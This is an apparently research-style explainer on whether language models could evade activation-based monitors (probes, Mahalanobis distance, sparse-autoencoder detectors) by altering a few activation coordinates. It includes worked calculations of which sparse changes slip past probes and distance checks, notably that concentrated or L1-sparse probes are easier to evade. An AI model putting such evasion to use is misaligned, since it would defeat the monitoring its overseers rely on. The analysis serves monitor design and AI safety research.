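# Can a model evade latent-space monitors by changing only a few activation dimensions?

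## What latent-space monitors read and what counts as a few dimensions

A latent-space monitor reads a language model's internal numbers instead of its text, and raises a flag when those numbers look harmful, deceptive or unusual. Developers want such monitors partly because text can mislead, and partly because they need little extra computation, since the model already produces the numbers. One worry is that a model under pressure to avoid the flag could learn to do so by changing only a handful of the thousands of numbers the monitor reads. How plausible that is depends on the design of the monitor, on how models store information, and to a surprising degree on what "a handful" means.

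### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length d. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard account of this process in a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. Each token has one running vector, called the residual stream. A layer takes weighted sums of the entries of that vector, computes something from them, and adds the result back in. The stream at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added, and each addition stays until another layer subtracts it. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token to another, and an MLP part, which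 works on each token separately. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into scores for the next token.

An activation is this vector at one layer for one token, and each of its entries is a coordinate. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and a d of 4,096, so a 1,000-token conversation produces about 131 million coordinates. A monitor reads a small fraction of them, often from one layer at one token.

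### Training a monitor and setting its threshold

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built monitors for lies and sabotage using a method typical of the field. They collected 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that the model has reason to believe is false. They ran the transcripts through a model with fixed weights and recorded its activations at six layers between 30% and 90% of its depth. They trained only a small classifier that turns the activations into a score.

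A monitor flags anything that scores above a chosen threshold, which is usually set to limit false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues scored the individual steps AI agents took and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores for harmless steps, so 1% of harmless steps were flagged. Recall at that false-positive rate is the share of bad cases that score above the threshold.

Many papers report a different number, the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss most bad cases when few false positives are allowed. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by tool-using agents, a probe for falsified reports reached an AUROC of 0.979 but caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a 2% false-positive rate and 18.9% at 1%. These misses occurred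 without any attempt to evade the probe, so any measurement of evasion has to start from the monitor's ordinary miss rate.

### The main kinds of monitor

A **linear probe** multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds the products and a bias, and flags the activation when the total, w·x + b, passes a threshold. With d = 4,096, that takes 4,097 trained numbers per layer. The probe works as well as it does because many concepts seem to correspond to a direction, a weighted combination of coordinates along which activations shift when the concept is present. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the architecture forces this for anything the model itself reads out through a linear map. They therefore define detection as projecting the activation onto the direction and comparing the result with a threshold.

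The **small nonlinear probe** of Hollinsworth and colleagues computes 256 weighted sums, sets the negative ones to zero and adds up the rest with further weights. For a large Qwen model with d = 4,096, this takes about a million trained parameters per layer. On held-out transcripts with that model, the probe averaged an AUROC of 0.956, compared with 0.925 for linear probes. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, studied a milder nonlinearity, in which the probe multiplies pairs of weighted sums. On a task that required comparing two tokens, this probe beat linear probes by 17 to 20 points of AUROC. Against a nonlinear probe, there may be no single direction that lowers the score for every activation, so an evader's best change depends on the current activation.

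A **probe that pools over tokens** combines many activations into one score. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried two, one of which joins the six layers into 24,576 numbers per token, compresses these to 64, and scores their average and covariance over the last exchange of the conversation. The other is a small transformer that attends across tokens and then across layers. Both exceeded 0.99 AUROC on the held-out transcripts. On agents attempting hidden sabotage, the designs differed less. For most of the larger models, all the designs scored within 0.05 of each other, and the pooling probes were clearly ahead only on Kimi K3 (0.98, against 0.89 for linear probes).

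All these designs learn from examples of bad behaviour, but a **distance-based monitor** needs only normal activations and flags whatever lies far from them. The usual measure is Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where normal activations vary little. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) computes it from the mean and covariance of trusted activations. It also tries the local outlier factor, which compares the density of points around an activation with the density around its neighbours. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler version, which takes the change in the activation from one layer to the next and divides each coordinate by its own standard deviation. The paper explains that the shifts that reveal misbehaviour occur in coordinates that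 barely change on clean inputs.

Monitors built without unsafe examples catch far fewer unsafe cases than monitors trained on them. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, compared the approaches on Llama-3-8B at a 5% false-positive rate. Mahalanobis distance, which needs no unsafe examples, caught 41% of unsafe cases, while a linear probe trained on unsafe examples caught 90%. The gap would presumably be smaller for kinds of harm absent from the probe's training data, which is the reason to use distance-based monitors.

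The last kind reads the output of a **sparse autoencoder**, a learned dictionary that rewrites an activation as a few active units, called features, from which it can approximately rebuild the activation. In some of the models that Chen and colleagues used, 4,096 coordinates become 16,384 features, of which about 100 are active at a time. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the features' total activity, and this penalty keeps most of them at zero. The monitor can be an ordinary classifier trained on the features. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) averages each feature over each of the two classes, keeps the 1,000 or so whose averages differ most, and fits a logistic regression to them. Chen and colleagues instead measure distance. They keep the 1 to 2% of features that fire most often on safe text and measure how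 far a new case lies from the nearest cluster of safe cases, which caught 46% in the same Llama-3-8B comparison. Features are easier to interpret than coordinates, but Saurez and colleagues point out that monitors using them have not consistently beaten simple linear probes in recent evaluations.

### Few coordinates, few features or few directions

"Changing only a few dimensions" can mean three things, and they come apart quickly.

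Changing a few dimensions can mean changing at most k of the 4,096 stored coordinates and leaving the others exactly as they were. Researchers in robust statistics study this kind of change as cellwise contamination, where individual entries in a data table are corrupted.

"A few dimensions" can mean a few features of a sparse autoencoder. Switching off one feature removes its contribution from the rebuilt activation. That contribution is a vector with 4,096 entries, generally all nonzero, so changing one feature normally changes every coordinate. The reverse holds more loosely, because one changed coordinate feeds into all 16,384 features, but most of them are zero and will stay zero.

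"A few dimensions" can also mean a few directions. A linear probe responds to exactly one direction, its weight vector w, and the other 4,095 perpendicular directions do not affect its score. In this sense, changing one dimension is always enough to evade a linear probe, but that isn't very informative because the concept may extend well beyond the direction that a given probe uses. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained a probe for deception, projected its direction out of the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated this. They found about 20 directions that encode deception in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, which is still a small share of the available directions.

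Moving an activation along one direction can change all of its coordinates. Suppose a linear probe adds the coordinates, subtracts 4, and flags any score above 0. The activation (2, −1, 4) scores 1, so it is flagged. Lowering each coordinate by 0.5, which is a move along the direction (1, 1, 1), gives (1.5, −1.5, 3.5). This scores −0.5 and is not flagged. A model that could change only one coordinate could get the same score by lowering the last one from 4 to 2.5. That edit is sparse, but it moves the activation farther, by 1.5 units instead of 0.87.

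The same space can also be described with a different basis, or choice of axes. In one such basis, the first axis points along (1, 1, 1), the second along (1, −1, 0) and the third along (1, 1, −2). The move that altered all three coordinates now alters only one, while the edit to a single coordinate now alters two. The points and the probe's classifications stay the same, but whether a change is sparse depends on both the change and the basis.

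### Whether the stored coordinates mean anything

This matters because the model's own basis is, in theory, arbitrary. Layers only take weighted sums of the stream and add to it, so if you rotate the stream and rotate every matrix that touches it to match, the model computes the same function. *ARO* (2026) gives the exact version of this result for transformers with RMSNorm, a common step that rescales a vector by its overall size. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves, for an idealised class of networks, that after a typical change of basis no coordinate of the new network is a multiple of any coordinate of the old one. Conversely, Lee and Kondor show that, under mild conditions, two models with identical output scores must have final-layer activations that differ only by an invertible linear map and perhaps a shift. Linear probes carry over under such a map, but probes that use only a few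 products of coordinates do not, and these failed when Lee and Kondor changed the basis in an experiment.

If the basis were arbitrary, each coordinate would carry about 1/√d of the length of a concept's direction, or 1/64 when d is 4,096. Changing only a few coordinates would then have very little effect along that direction.

Trained models depart from this. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 1,280 coordinates and found that in a typical layer 20 to 60 of them sometimes took extreme values. When they trained a similar model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers, the extremes vanished from the stream and the model performed just as well. They ruled out normalisation and rounding as causes and tentatively attributed the extremes to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales its updates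 separately for each stored number. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) supports part of this explanation on a small matrix-fitting problem. Rotating the basis made no difference to plain gradient descent beyond rounding error, but it changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size. The stored coordinates are therefore not interchangeable, but the few that take extreme values do not necessarily carry the concepts a monitor is meant to detect.

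### Where a change comes from

An experimenter can overwrite any coordinate directly. A model at work has no such access to itself, and its activations change for other reasons.

Changing the input, either the prompt or the model's own earlier output, changes the activation without changing the weights. Whoever chooses the words controls the activation only indirectly, through the layers' processing of them.

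The developer may train the model further for some ordinary purpose, such as improving its code or teaching it a new language. This changes the weights and therefore the activations, but the monitor stays the same. The monitor may become less accurate as a result, though the training doesn't specifically push activations toward the side the monitor doesn't flag.

The worry arises when training rewards a low monitor score. A developer might do this on purpose, to discourage the flagged behaviour, or by accident, for example by discarding flagged transcripts from the training data. Training then pushes the model towards anything that lowers the score, and honest behaviour is only one way to do that. But the reward does not favour sparse changes. Training usually adjusts very many weights slightly, and a penalty on the score does not depend on how many activation coordinates change.

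### Why a change to a few coordinates spreads

If one coordinate of the stream rises just before a layer, the stream carries that rise forward unchanged. The layer first rescales its input by the vector's overall size, which shifts every entry a little. It then computes thousands of weighted sums, nearly all of which include the altered coordinate. Another full matrix maps the result back into the stream, which changes all 4,096 coordinates. After one layer, the stream has one sizeable change and 4,095 mostly small ones. Attention also copies some of the disturbance to later tokens.

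Hardware researchers have traced how corrupted values spread through a model because stray chip faults can cause them. In *ATTNChecker*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2024) corrupted single entries inside the attention step of four language models. Depending on the matrix, one bad entry corrupted a full row or column after the next multiplication, and in some cases soon spread across both rows and columns. They used infinities and similar extreme values, which persist through any sum, so the experiment shows where a change can spread but not how much of an ordinary change would remain when it got there.

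Ordinary changes to activations tend to spread and fade together. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added a vector to the residual stream and found that, over later layers, the stream moved back toward its undisturbed trajectory and the component along the added vector shrank exponentially. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped single bits during computation and found that faults in the last three or four layers hurt accuracy more than earlier ones. On a science quiz with a 32-layer model, accuracy was 81.3 to 82.2% for faults in the first 29 layers and 80.2 to 80.4% for faults in the last three. They suggest that later layers correct part of the error. The difference is small and concerns answers rather than activations, but it is consistent with changes fading as they pass through later layers.

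However, these effects do not always fade completely, and changing a few well-chosen directions can strongly affect behaviour. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found that scrambling about four directions close to the model's next prediction, early in the network, changed that prediction as much as halving the component along thousands of other directions, even though later layers partly repaired the damage.

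A count of changed coordinates needs a tolerance, because one layer after an edit almost every coordinate has moved by some amount. It also needs to specify a layer, because an edit to five coordinates at layer 20 will change thousands at layer 21, where a second probe may be reading. This mixing also makes it harder for a model to produce a sparse change through its own computation. Any difference in its earlier layers will change nearly every coordinate at the monitored layer, unless the model has also learned to cancel the unwanted changes.

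### The question

A monitor gives an activation x a score above its threshold during a run in which the model performs the behavior the monitor is meant to detect. Can changing at most k of the d entries of x, with k far smaller than d, bring the score below the threshold while the model still performs that behavior?

The condition on behaviour is important because, without it, a model could count as evading the monitor simply by becoming honest, which is what the developer wanted. Finding a suitable change for a single activation is also not enough. To evade reliably, a model must use its own weights to produce a suitable change for nearly every activation that would otherwise raise the flag, possibly at different entries each time.

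## Calculation: what changing k dimensions does to a probe score and to a distance

A linear probe scores an activation x as w·x + b, so adding a change δ to x alters the score by w·δ, the sum of each coordinate's change multiplied by its weight. If only k coordinates change, only their k products contribute to this sum. An activation that scores m above the threshold reaches the threshold when those products add up to −m, and evades the probe when they add up to less than −m.

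Without a limit on the size of the moves, one coordinate with any nonzero weight is enough, which is why no linear classifier can withstand unbounded changes. But an enormous value in one coordinate is easy to spot and would probably disrupt the model's behaviour, so it is more useful to ask how small the moves can be. To keep the largest move as small as possible, an adversary picks the k coordinates with the largest weights (ignoring sign) and moves them all by the same amount, each in the direction that lowers the score. If one of them moved less, another would have to move more. The size of each move is then

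c = m / (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₖ|),

where w₁ to wₖ are the k largest weights. The answer therefore depends on how concentrated w is.

### Even weights and concentrated weights

Suppose an activation has d = 4,096 coordinates, which on ordinary text are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation (sd) 1. If the probe's weight vector w has length 1, probe scores on ordinary text also have an sd of 1. Consider an activation that scores 3 units above the threshold.

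If all the weights are equal, each is 1/64. Ten of them add up to 0.156, so ten coordinates must each move by 3/0.156 = 19.2 sd. A normally distributed coordinate would practically never reach such a value by chance.

Now suppose that ten coordinates hold half of the squared weight, split equally. Each has a weight of 0.224 (the square root of 0.05), and the ten weights add up to 2.24. Each coordinate must move by only 1.34 sd, and an ordinary coordinate is farther than that from its average 18% of the time. The required move is one-fourteenth of that in the previous case, although the margin, the budget k and the length of w are the same.

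The concentrated probe is already close to the worst case. The k largest weights of a vector of length 1 add up to at most √k, so ten coordinates must move by at least 3/√10 = 0.95 sd. If k coordinates hold a share q of the squared weight in equal parts, each must move by m/√(kq) to change the score by m. For ten coordinates, that is 3 sd if their share is 10% and 9.5 sd if it is 1%.

If each coordinate can move by at most 3 sd, evading the even probe requires changing 64 coordinates and evading the concentrated probe requires changing five. With a limit of 1 sd, the numbers are 192 and about 80.

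In a real model, the coordinates have different standard deviations. The formula still works if you first multiply each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation. Skipping this step can mislead, because a coordinate with a small weight but a very large standard deviation may contribute more to the score than any other, and trained models do have a few coordinates that take extreme values.

The participation ratio, (sum of w²)² divided by the sum of w⁴, is a common measure of how many coordinates a weight vector effectively uses. It is 4,096 for the even probe and about 40 for the concentrated one, where it exceeds ten because half of the squared weight lies on the other 4,086 coordinates. The ratio doesn't fully determine how easy a sparse evasion is. A probe with 40 equal weights and no others also has a ratio of 40, but ten of its coordinates would each have to move by 1.9 sd, compared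 with 1.34 for the concentrated probe. The sum of a probe's k largest weights is just as easy to compute and directly determines how far k coordinates must move. Whether a trained probe is closer to the even example or the concentrated one has to be measured.

### The same drop spread over every coordinate

An adversary with no limit on the number of dimensions it can change would lower the score by m with the shortest possible change, which runs along w and has a length of 3 in the example. With even weights, each coordinate moves by only 3/64 = 0.047 sd.

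For the even probe, the ten-coordinate change has a length of 60.7, which is 20 times the minimum. For the concentrated probe, the sparse change has a length of 4.24, only 1.4 times the minimum. Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for leaving coordinates unchanged, so a model trained against an even probe would more likely learn a change close to the dense one.

### Mahalanobis distance and its dilution

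A distance-based monitor might catch what the probe now misses. The squared Mahalanobis distance of an activation x is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where μ is the average of the normal activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair. In the example Σ is the identity matrix, so D² is just the sum of the squared coordinates. Each one contributes 1 on average, with a variance of 2. The total averages 4,096 with an sd of √8,192 = 90.5, and a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary activations lies at about 4,310.

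A change adds roughly its own squared length to D². The ten moves of 19.2 sd each add about 3,700, which is 40 standard deviations of D² and easy to detect. The ten moves of 1.34 sd each add 18, and the change spread along w adds 9. Both increases are too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation in D².

These figures assume the activation was ordinary before the change. The flagged activation starts unusually far from the average along w, and lowering its score removes part of that distance. If the probe's threshold allows 1% false positives and nothing else about the activation is unusual, each figure falls by about 32. The two small changes would then leave the activation slightly closer to the average than before.

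The distance monitor also misses some large changes. A single coordinate 10 sd from its average adds only 100 to D², so the total stays below the threshold of 4,310 about nine times in ten. If there were 100 coordinates instead of 4,096, D² would average 100 with an sd of 14, and the monitor would flag the same deviation almost every time. The ordinary variation of the other 4,095 coordinates makes the change harder to detect, and a lone coordinate has to be about 14.6 sd off before the monitor flags it half the time.

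### Checking each coordinate separately

The obvious remedy is to flag an activation if any coordinate is too far from its average. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 1%, each of the 4,096 coordinates can trigger a false alarm on only about one activation in 400,000, which puts the limit at about 4.7 sd. This check catches the coordinate that is 10 sd off and the ten that moved by 19.2 sd, but not moves of 1.34 or 0.047 sd.

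*Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2010) compares tests for whether a few of p noisy measurements have shifted. If only one has shifted, a test on the sum of squares needs a shift of the order of p^(1/4), which is 8 when p = 4,096. A test on the largest value, called the Max test, needs a shift of only about √(2 log p), or 4.1. These are growth rates for large p. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the worked example requires larger shifts, 14.6 sd for the sum of squares and 4.7 sd for the largest value, a ratio of about three instead of two.

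The best test depends on how many measurements have shifted. At p = 4,096, the results of Arias-Castro and colleagues favour the sum of squares when 64 or more have shifted and the Max test when eight or fewer have. In between, higher criticism beats both. It counts the measurements above each of a range of levels and compares those counts with the numbers expected by chance.

When the shifts are small enough, no test does much better than guessing. Their formula puts this limit at about 1.9 sd for ten shifted measurements out of 4,096, and the concentrated probe's ten moves of 1.34 sd fall below it. The theory assumes that the tester doesn't know which measurements to look at, whereas a probe's designer knows where its weight lies. That knowledge may not help much, because if the flagged activation is otherwise ordinary, its ten heavy coordinates average about 1.2 sd above normal before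 the change and 0.15 sd below normal after it, so they look normal after the evasion.

Some monitors count the coordinates that deviate beyond a fixed threshold. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, by Min, Pham and Sun, describes an earlier monitor, BadActs, that uses a limit of three sds per neuron. In the worked example, about 11 of an activation's 4,096 coordinates exceed three sds by chance. One more deviant coordinate raises the count to 12, which is within normal variation, while ten more raise it to 21, about three sds above the usual count.

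The table compares four changes that each lower the probe's score by exactly 3. A slightly larger version of any of them gets past the probe, so the last two columns show how the other monitors would respond.

| Change | Move per changed coordinate | Added to D² | Distance monitor | Per-coordinate check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten coordinates, even weights | 19.2 sd | about 3,700 | flags | flags |
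| One heavy coordinate, concentrated weights | 13.4 sd | 180 | misses about two times in three | flags |
| Ten heavy coordinates, concentrated weights | 1.34 sd | 18 | misses | misses |
| All coordinates, even weights | 0.047 sd | 9 | misses | misses |

Adding both checks makes it much harder to evade an even probe by changing only a few coordinates. The model must change at least 41 coordinates to stay under the 4.7 sd limit, and about 170, each by about 1.1 sd, to keep the total distance under its threshold as well. The checks help a concentrated probe much less, because the model can evade it while keeping the ten heavy coordinates within their ordinary range. Penalizing the absolute size of the weights during training tends to leave only a few of them nonzero, which makes a probe easier to interpret but also easier to evade with changes to a few coordinates.

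### What the independence assumption hides

Real coordinates are correlated, but some of the results still hold. D² averages exactly d for any invertible covariance matrix, because dividing by the variance makes every direction contribute equally on average. Dilution therefore still occurs even if most of the variance lies in a few directions.

The figure of 9 also holds when dimensions are correlated. For any covariance matrix Σ, the change that lowers the score by m while adding least to D² is −mΣw/(wᵀΣw). It adds (m/s)², where s is the standard deviation of the probe's score on ordinary text, so a margin of 3 standard deviations adds 9 to the D² of an activation that was ordinary to begin with. On a flagged case, the same change lowers D², however large the margin, because it brings an unusually high score back toward the average.

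The full distance also doesn't depend on the choice of axes. According to *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?* (2026), any invertible linear transformation leaves Mahalanobis scores unchanged, provided the mean and covariance are transformed too. Such a transformation can turn a change to one coordinate into a change to all of them, so the distance can't depend on sparsity itself.

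Correlation does affect how large a distance a particular sparse change produces. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) writes the distance as a sum over the covariance matrix's eigenvectors, with each squared deviation divided by the variance in that direction. A deviation in a low-variance direction therefore counts heavily, and moving one coordinate without the others that normally move with it produces such a deviation. The 100 for a single coordinate 10 sd off is a minimum, reached only when that coordinate is uncorrelated with the rest.

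How much the low-variance directions contribute varies by model. Janiak and colleagues tested how well unfamiliar images could be detected from image models' activations, using only the directions with the most variance and then only those with the least. For one vision transformer, detection worked best with mainly the low-variance directions. Some models needed only a few of the high-variance directions, while others needed most of the full set.

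Many monitors avoid the full covariance matrix because it is hard to estimate. With 4,096 coordinates it has 8.4 million distinct entries, and an estimate from a few hundred examples has no inverse. Min and colleagues calibrate on 200 clean examples, so they keep only the mean and sd of each coordinate at each layer. This diagonal version loses the extra sensitivity to a coordinate that moves alone. Correlation also makes its sum of squared standardized deviations vary more. If every pair of coordinates had a correlation of 0.1, the sd of the sum would rise from 90.5 to about 590, and a single coordinate 10 sd off would be even harder to detect.

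The per-coordinate check handles dependence between coordinates better, because the chance that at least one coordinate raises a false alarm is never more than the sum of the individual chances, however the coordinates are related. *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals with Gaussian or heavier tail* (2020) makes this point in the test's favour, and adds that even weak dependence can greatly change how higher criticism behaves on clean data.

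The weakness of the 4.7 sd limit is that it assumes each coordinate is normally distributed. Setting the limit requires knowing what value each coordinate exceeds once in 400,000 activations, and neither 200 examples nor the roughly 206,000 that Chen and colleagues collected per model are enough to measure that value directly. If a coordinate occasionally takes extreme values, a limit of 4.7 sd would cause constant false alarms. The designer has to raise the limit for such coordinates, which gives an evader more room to change them.

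### When the length of the vector drives the distance

The worked example also assumes that all ordinary activations have nearly the same length. If coordinates are independent and normal, the squared length varies by only about 2%. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that the lengths of real features can vary far more, which can make the distance a poor detector.

They studied image classifiers, using the vector just before the final layer. They computed an average vector for each of 1,000 image classes and one covariance matrix shared by all classes. An image counts as foreign if its vector is too far from the nearest class average. They proved that if the vectors in a class were normally distributed, their lengths would cluster tightly around one value. In SwinV2-B, whose vectors have 1,024 coordinates, the lengths instead varied strongly both within and between classes. Longer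 vectors were farther from the nearest class average, whether or not the image was foreign.

To test this, Müller and Hein multiplied the vectors of foreign images by a constant, which changed their length but not their direction. Doubling the length made the monitor flag every foreign image. It flagged none at lengths from about half the original down to zero. This dependence on length also explains some odd failures on plain black or single-colour images, which tend to produce short vectors.

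Their remedy is to divide every vector by its length before computing the averages, the covariance and the distance. This reduced the share of foreign images that passed from 42.5% to 34.9% on average across 44 models and five sets of foreign images, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images. The share fell in 41 of the 44 models, and two of the three exceptions came from a training recipe that already produces vectors of similar length. Janiak and colleagues later found that dividing by the full length isn't always best. They instead divided by a power of the length, chosen for each model using only ordinary images, and this usually worked better than full normalisation or none.

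Shrinking a vector changes every coordinate, so it isn't a sparse evasion, but it takes only one number to describe. It may also do little to disrupt a language model. Each layer rescales its input by the vector's overall size, so halving the stream would barely alter what the next layer computes, although whatever that layer adds would then count for twice as much relative to the stream. Müller and Hein did not test language models, so it is still unknown whether the distance has the same weakness there.

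Normalising activations makes a distance monitor somewhat worse at detecting large sparse changes. In the worked example, the average is 0 and all directions have the same variance, so every normalised activation is equally far from the average, and even the change that added 3,700 would add nothing. Real activations have a nonzero average and unequal variances, so a normalised distance still carries information about direction. A per-coordinate check can restore the lost detection power. In the example, the ten coordinates that moved by 19.2 sd would still be about 14 sd from the average after rescaling.

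### Distance, diagonal and feature-count detectors compared

This suggests that the choice of detector should matter a great deal for sparse anomalies. However, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, by Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, compared several detectors on the same anomalies and found only small differences.

They fine-tuned two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer correctly when the prompt contained any of 16 "Alice-like" names and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained any of 16 "Bob-like" names. They fitted each detector only to easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested it on hard questions with 12 other names of each kind. A good detector would give the Bob-like cases higher scores.

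For Llama, Mahalanobis distance on the activations had an average AUROC of 0.741. A diagonal distance on sparse-autoencoder features, which treats the features as independent, had 0.729, and a count of active features that had never been active in the trusted examples had 0.737. Each new feature adds 1 to the count however strongly it is active, while a distance grows with the size of the deviation, but this difference hardly mattered for these anomalies.

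AUROC depended much more on the task than on the detector. The average over all detectors tested on Llama was between 0.89 and 0.97 on each of five arithmetic tasks. It was 0.49 on questions about city populations and 0.53 on questions about sentiment, no better than guessing, although the model had learned to treat the two sets of names differently. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis and feature-count detectors had a correlation of 0.99, so the two detectors succeed and fail on the same tasks, but they may not flag the same individual cases.

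One of Johnston and colleagues' measurements agrees with the dilution calculation. They divided the squared distance between the centres of the Alice-like and Bob-like activations by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. In the worked example the total variance is 4,096, so a ratio of 0.01 adds about 41 to D², less than half its standard deviation, and gives an AUROC of about 0.63. A ratio of 0.1 adds about 410 and gives an AUROC above 0.99. The calculation therefore puts the change from failure to success in the right range, but the agreement is only rough because real activations are neither independent nor equally variable.

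The anomalies in that study came from ordinary fine-tuning, without pressure to avoid the detectors. They probably involved many coordinates and features at once, in which case a distance, a diagonal distance and a count would all respond. A deliberately sparse change could affect some of these measures much more than others.

Reading fewer dimensions reduces dilution. Chen and colleagues measured distance over all sparse-autoencoder features, then over only those that fire most often on safe text. The restriction raised the AUROC from 0.781 to 0.900 and from 0.766 to 0.856 for the two largest of their six models. For the other four, the AUROC changed by at most 0.014. But the restricted score leaves out nearly all the features, and a model could change any number of the omitted ones without altering its score, unless the change also moved the activation to a different cluster of safe examples.

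## Robust statistics: data with a few corrupted cells per row

The monitors in the worked example use a mean and a covariance matrix, which a developer estimates from a reference set of normal activations. A few bad numbers in that set can distort both. Suppose a coordinate normally has a mean of 0 and an sd of 1, but takes the value 100 in one of 1,000 reference activations. Its estimated sd rises to 3.3, so a later value of 10 appears to be only 3 sd from the mean and passes the 4.7 sd check.

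Robust statistics looks for estimates that stay accurate when some of the data are corrupted. Here the data are the reference set, a table with one row per activation and one column per coordinate, and each entry is called a cell. Since the 1960s, statisticians in this field have mostly studied tables in which some whole rows are corrupted. They have done much less work on tables in which many rows each contain a few corrupted cells, the case closer to a sparse change.

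### Bad rows and bad cells

The older model, named after John Tukey and Peter Huber, describes casewise contamination. Each observed row X is either a clean row Y or a row Z that could come from anywhere:

X = (1 − B)Y + BZ,

where B is 1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise. Alqallaf, Van Aelst and colleagues (2009), in *Propagation of Outliers in Multivariate Data*, gave every column its own switch:

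X = (I − B)Y + BZ,

where I is the identity matrix and B is now a diagonal matrix. In their independent-cell model, each of its d diagonal entries is 1 with probability ε, independently of the others. One row may have no bad cells and the next may have three.

A row is clean only if all d of its cells are, so if a fraction ε of cells are bad, the expected share of spoiled rows is 1 − (1 − ε)^d. For 5% bad cells, *Cellwise Outliers* (Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2026) gives this share as 51% at d = 14 and 97% at d = 70. At d = 4,096, 0.1% bad cells, or about four per activation, spoil 98% of rows, and one bad cell in 5,900 spoils half.

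Casewise methods rely on a clean majority of rows, so they fail once most rows contain a corrupted cell. The minimum covariance determinant (MCD), for example, searches for the half of the rows that fit together most tightly and estimates the average and covariance from those. Alqallaf and colleagues tested it on 100 rows with 15 columns, adding a constant to 15% of the cells in each column, which corrupts at least one cell in about 91% of rows. As they increased the constant, the error of the MCD's estimated centre grew without limit, while the column medians hardly moved.

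### Why robustness to bad cells requires a choice of basis

The cellwise breakdown value of an estimator is the smallest share of cells per column that an adversary must replace to make the estimate arbitrarily wrong. The casewise version, which counts replaced rows, can reach almost 50%. Hubert and colleagues give a much lower upper limit for the cellwise value, about 1/d for data with d columns, if the estimate of the centre rotates along with the data.

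*Challenges of cellwise outliers* (Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2023) proves this with a geometric argument. The points whose coordinates add up to some enormous number form a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat plane in d dimensions. Changing one cell is enough to move any row onto it. If the adversary changes column 1 in the first row, column 2 in the second and so on, every row ends up on the hyperplane although only 1/d of each column has changed. Reflecting the data in that hyperplane leaves every point where it was, so the estimate must also stay where it was, which means it lies on the hyperplane.

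The same trick breaks covariance estimators that are affine-equivariant, as nearly all the common ones are. This means that the estimate transforms correctly when someone stretches, shears or rotates the data. Once all the points lie on a hyperplane, the variance perpendicular to it is zero, so the estimated matrix has no inverse and the monitor cannot compute a Mahalanobis distance. The limit is again about 1/d.

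For 4,096 coordinates, 1/d is 0.024%. In a reference set of 206,000 activations, about the number Chen and colleagues collected per model, that is only 51 cells per coordinate, but the adversary would have to alter one cell in practically every reference activation.

The median of each column avoids the limit and withstands up to 50% bad cells per column. It can do so because it depends on the axes, so rotating the data first generally gives a different centre. *The Cellwise Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimator* (Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2023) gives the example of the point (10, 0, 0, 0), which a rotation can turn into (5, 5, 5, 5). The usual casewise methods treat both points alike, while a cellwise method counts one bad cell in the first and four in the second.

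A method can't both protect against bad cells and give results that don't depend on the basis. The designer has to decide which axes a corruption is likely to follow, and the method protects only against corruption that is sparse along those axes. For example, suppressing one sparse-autoencoder feature produces one bad cell in a table of features but usually 4,096 in a table of coordinates. However, the standard cellwise methods don't suit a table of features, because they assume columns that are roughly normal in their centre, and most features are zero on most inputs. A column that is mostly zeros has a median absolute deviation of zero, so the methods fail at the first step, which is to divide by a robust measure of spread.

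### What whitening does to a bad cell

Some monitors whiten activations before scoring them. They subtract the mean and multiply by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix, so that the new entries are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Each new entry is a weighted sum of the old ones, so one corrupted cell can contaminate all the new entries.

Alqallaf and colleagues call this the propagation of outliers. A table transformed by a matrix A follows the independent-cell model only if AB = BA, which in general requires A to be diagonal. Mixing columns therefore generally breaks the model, though rescaling each column separately does not. In a small demonstration, they replaced two columns, each with 30% bad cells, with two weighted sums of those columns. About 51% of the values in each new column then included at least one bad cell, and the medians no longer described the clean data.

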